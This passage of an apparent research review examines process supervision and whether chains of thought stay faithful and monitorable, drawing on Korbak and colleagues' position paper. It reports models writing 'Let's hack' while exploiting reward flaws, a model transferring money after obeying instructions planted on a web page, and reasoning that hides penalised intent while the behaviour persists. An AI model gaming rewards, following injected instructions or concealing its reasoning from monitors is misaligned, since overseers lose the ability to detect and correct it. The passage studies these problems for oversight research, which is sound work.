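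This is the best evidence that supervising text can change how a model reaches its answers. But the three-billion-parameter model learned by imitating examples, which taught it a method it lacked, and nobody graded the steps it wrote itself. A model that can already solve the problem without writing out steps has less need for the written method.

Attempts to reward steps directly have had mixed results. Pham and colleagues report that adding rewards for supported steps to reinforcement learning improved both accuracy and the reliability of the reasoning. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tested grades from a language model, rules that matched intermediate values, and scores based on the model's uncertainty, but none gave a useful training signal for any of three model sizes. A plausible signal for linear algebra was also quite different from one for logic. Neither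 result shows whether the model's answers came to depend on the rewarded steps. Training for faithfulness itself has produced small measured gains in how much models rely on the text.

Penalising undesirable reasoning can remove it from the text while the behaviour remains.

### Further training and more capable models

Yu and colleagues' experiment offers some encouragement. After the model learned to imitate the stronger model's reasoning, it kept relying more on its own text as it trained on outcomes alone. Without those examples, outcome training reduced this reliance for 19 of the 40 puzzles and consistently increased it only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Early supervision can therefore have effects that last through later training, at least in a small model that benefits from the steps.

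Longer-term pressures, however, work against supervising the steps, and reasoning models already learn mainly from results. Stuhlmüller and Byun observed that developers can almost always improve a system on any one measure by training all its parts together for that measure, but that doing so "messes with the meaning of the components". They hoped that one part of a process-based system could reject any change that would blur another part's role. A commenter on their post doubted this, arguing that whoever maintained such a system would still face strong pressure to optimise it for results.

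Korbak and colleagues say that some less obvious pressures might matter. If human raters see the reasoning, their preferences about it can influence later training, even when the reward for that training doesn't depend on the reasoning. Developers may also use a monitor to find and fix flaws in their training tasks, which over many training runs could favour models whose reasoning the monitor doesn't flag.

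Greater capability also weakens the first premise, because a model that can solve more problems without writing out steps relies less on the steps it writes. Better graders won't fix this, because even a perfectly accurate grader can be grading steps that the answer no longer depends on.

### Steps that justify an answer they did not produce

Correct steps can justify an answer even if they did not produce it, as a checked proof or program can. This claim is weaker than saying that supervising the steps supervises the process, but it avoids most of the problems above. It requires only that the grader can recognise correct steps and that the steps together establish the answer.

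Much of the demonstrated value of process supervision doesn't depend on whether the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer. Uesato and colleagues used a grader trained on step labels to choose among a model's solutions, and 14.1% of the chosen answers were wrong. When the system declined to answer the 30% of questions on which the grader was least confident, the error rate on the rest fell to 2.7%. This large practical gain would be the same if the model had settled on every answer before writing the steps.

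The check has to cover the whole argument, though. In Pandit and colleagues' study, more than half of the steps Claude Sonnet 4 wrote were correct, but only four of its 72 solutions were correct throughout. Many questions also have no set of steps that would establish the answer. For example, a hiring recommendation can consist entirely of true statements and still be biased by what it leaves out.

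A justification also gives a reader reason to accept only the particular proof or calculation it supports. It gives no reason to expect the same model to behave well on tasks where nobody can check the steps, and those are the tasks where Stuhlmüller and Byun most wanted process supervision to help.

### What unfaithful text can still reveal

Another surviving claim is about reading the text rather than grading it. Its best-known defence is a 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, whose 41 authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. They compare a chain of thought, which they don't claim is faithful, to the activations at a single layer. Both give an incomplete picture of how a model reached its output but can still be worth examining.

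They base their case on what they call the externalized reasoning property: models need to use their written reasoning as working memory on hard tasks, and people can read that reasoning by default. They also cite models that wrote "Let's hack" while exploiting a flaw in their reward, and one that wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to" after falling for instructions planted on a web page. Reading the reasoning has also exposed problems with tests, such as software bugs and models having memorised the answers.

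*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, similarly calls legible reasoning useful for oversight "even if not entirely faithful".

Monitoring the written steps can be useful even when they are incomplete. A written plan to cheat is a reason to investigate even if the model had other motives it didn't mention. A monitor that raises many false alarms can still be useful when having the model try again takes little time or compute. Harmless-looking text is much weaker evidence that the model is behaving well, as Korbak and colleagues warn for tasks that a model can do without writing out its reasoning.

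Grading a model's reasoning steps can make them less useful to a monitor, because the rewards train the model to make its reasoning look good. Korbak and colleagues still think process supervision could make models reason more safely and help with tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. They say a developer might reasonably use it if it greatly improved a model's alignment and made the model only slightly harder to monitor. They also worry that a firm commitment to preserving chains of thought in their present form could rule out better methods.

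They recommend that developers measure how monitorable each model is, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability falls during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. They take no position on whether companies should show users the reasoning. Users who saw it could report problems, but companies would also be under pressure to train the model to make it more presentable.

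Korbak and colleagues expected the externalized reasoning property to hold for fewer tasks as models learned to do more reasoning in their activations. The results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that this is happening quickly.
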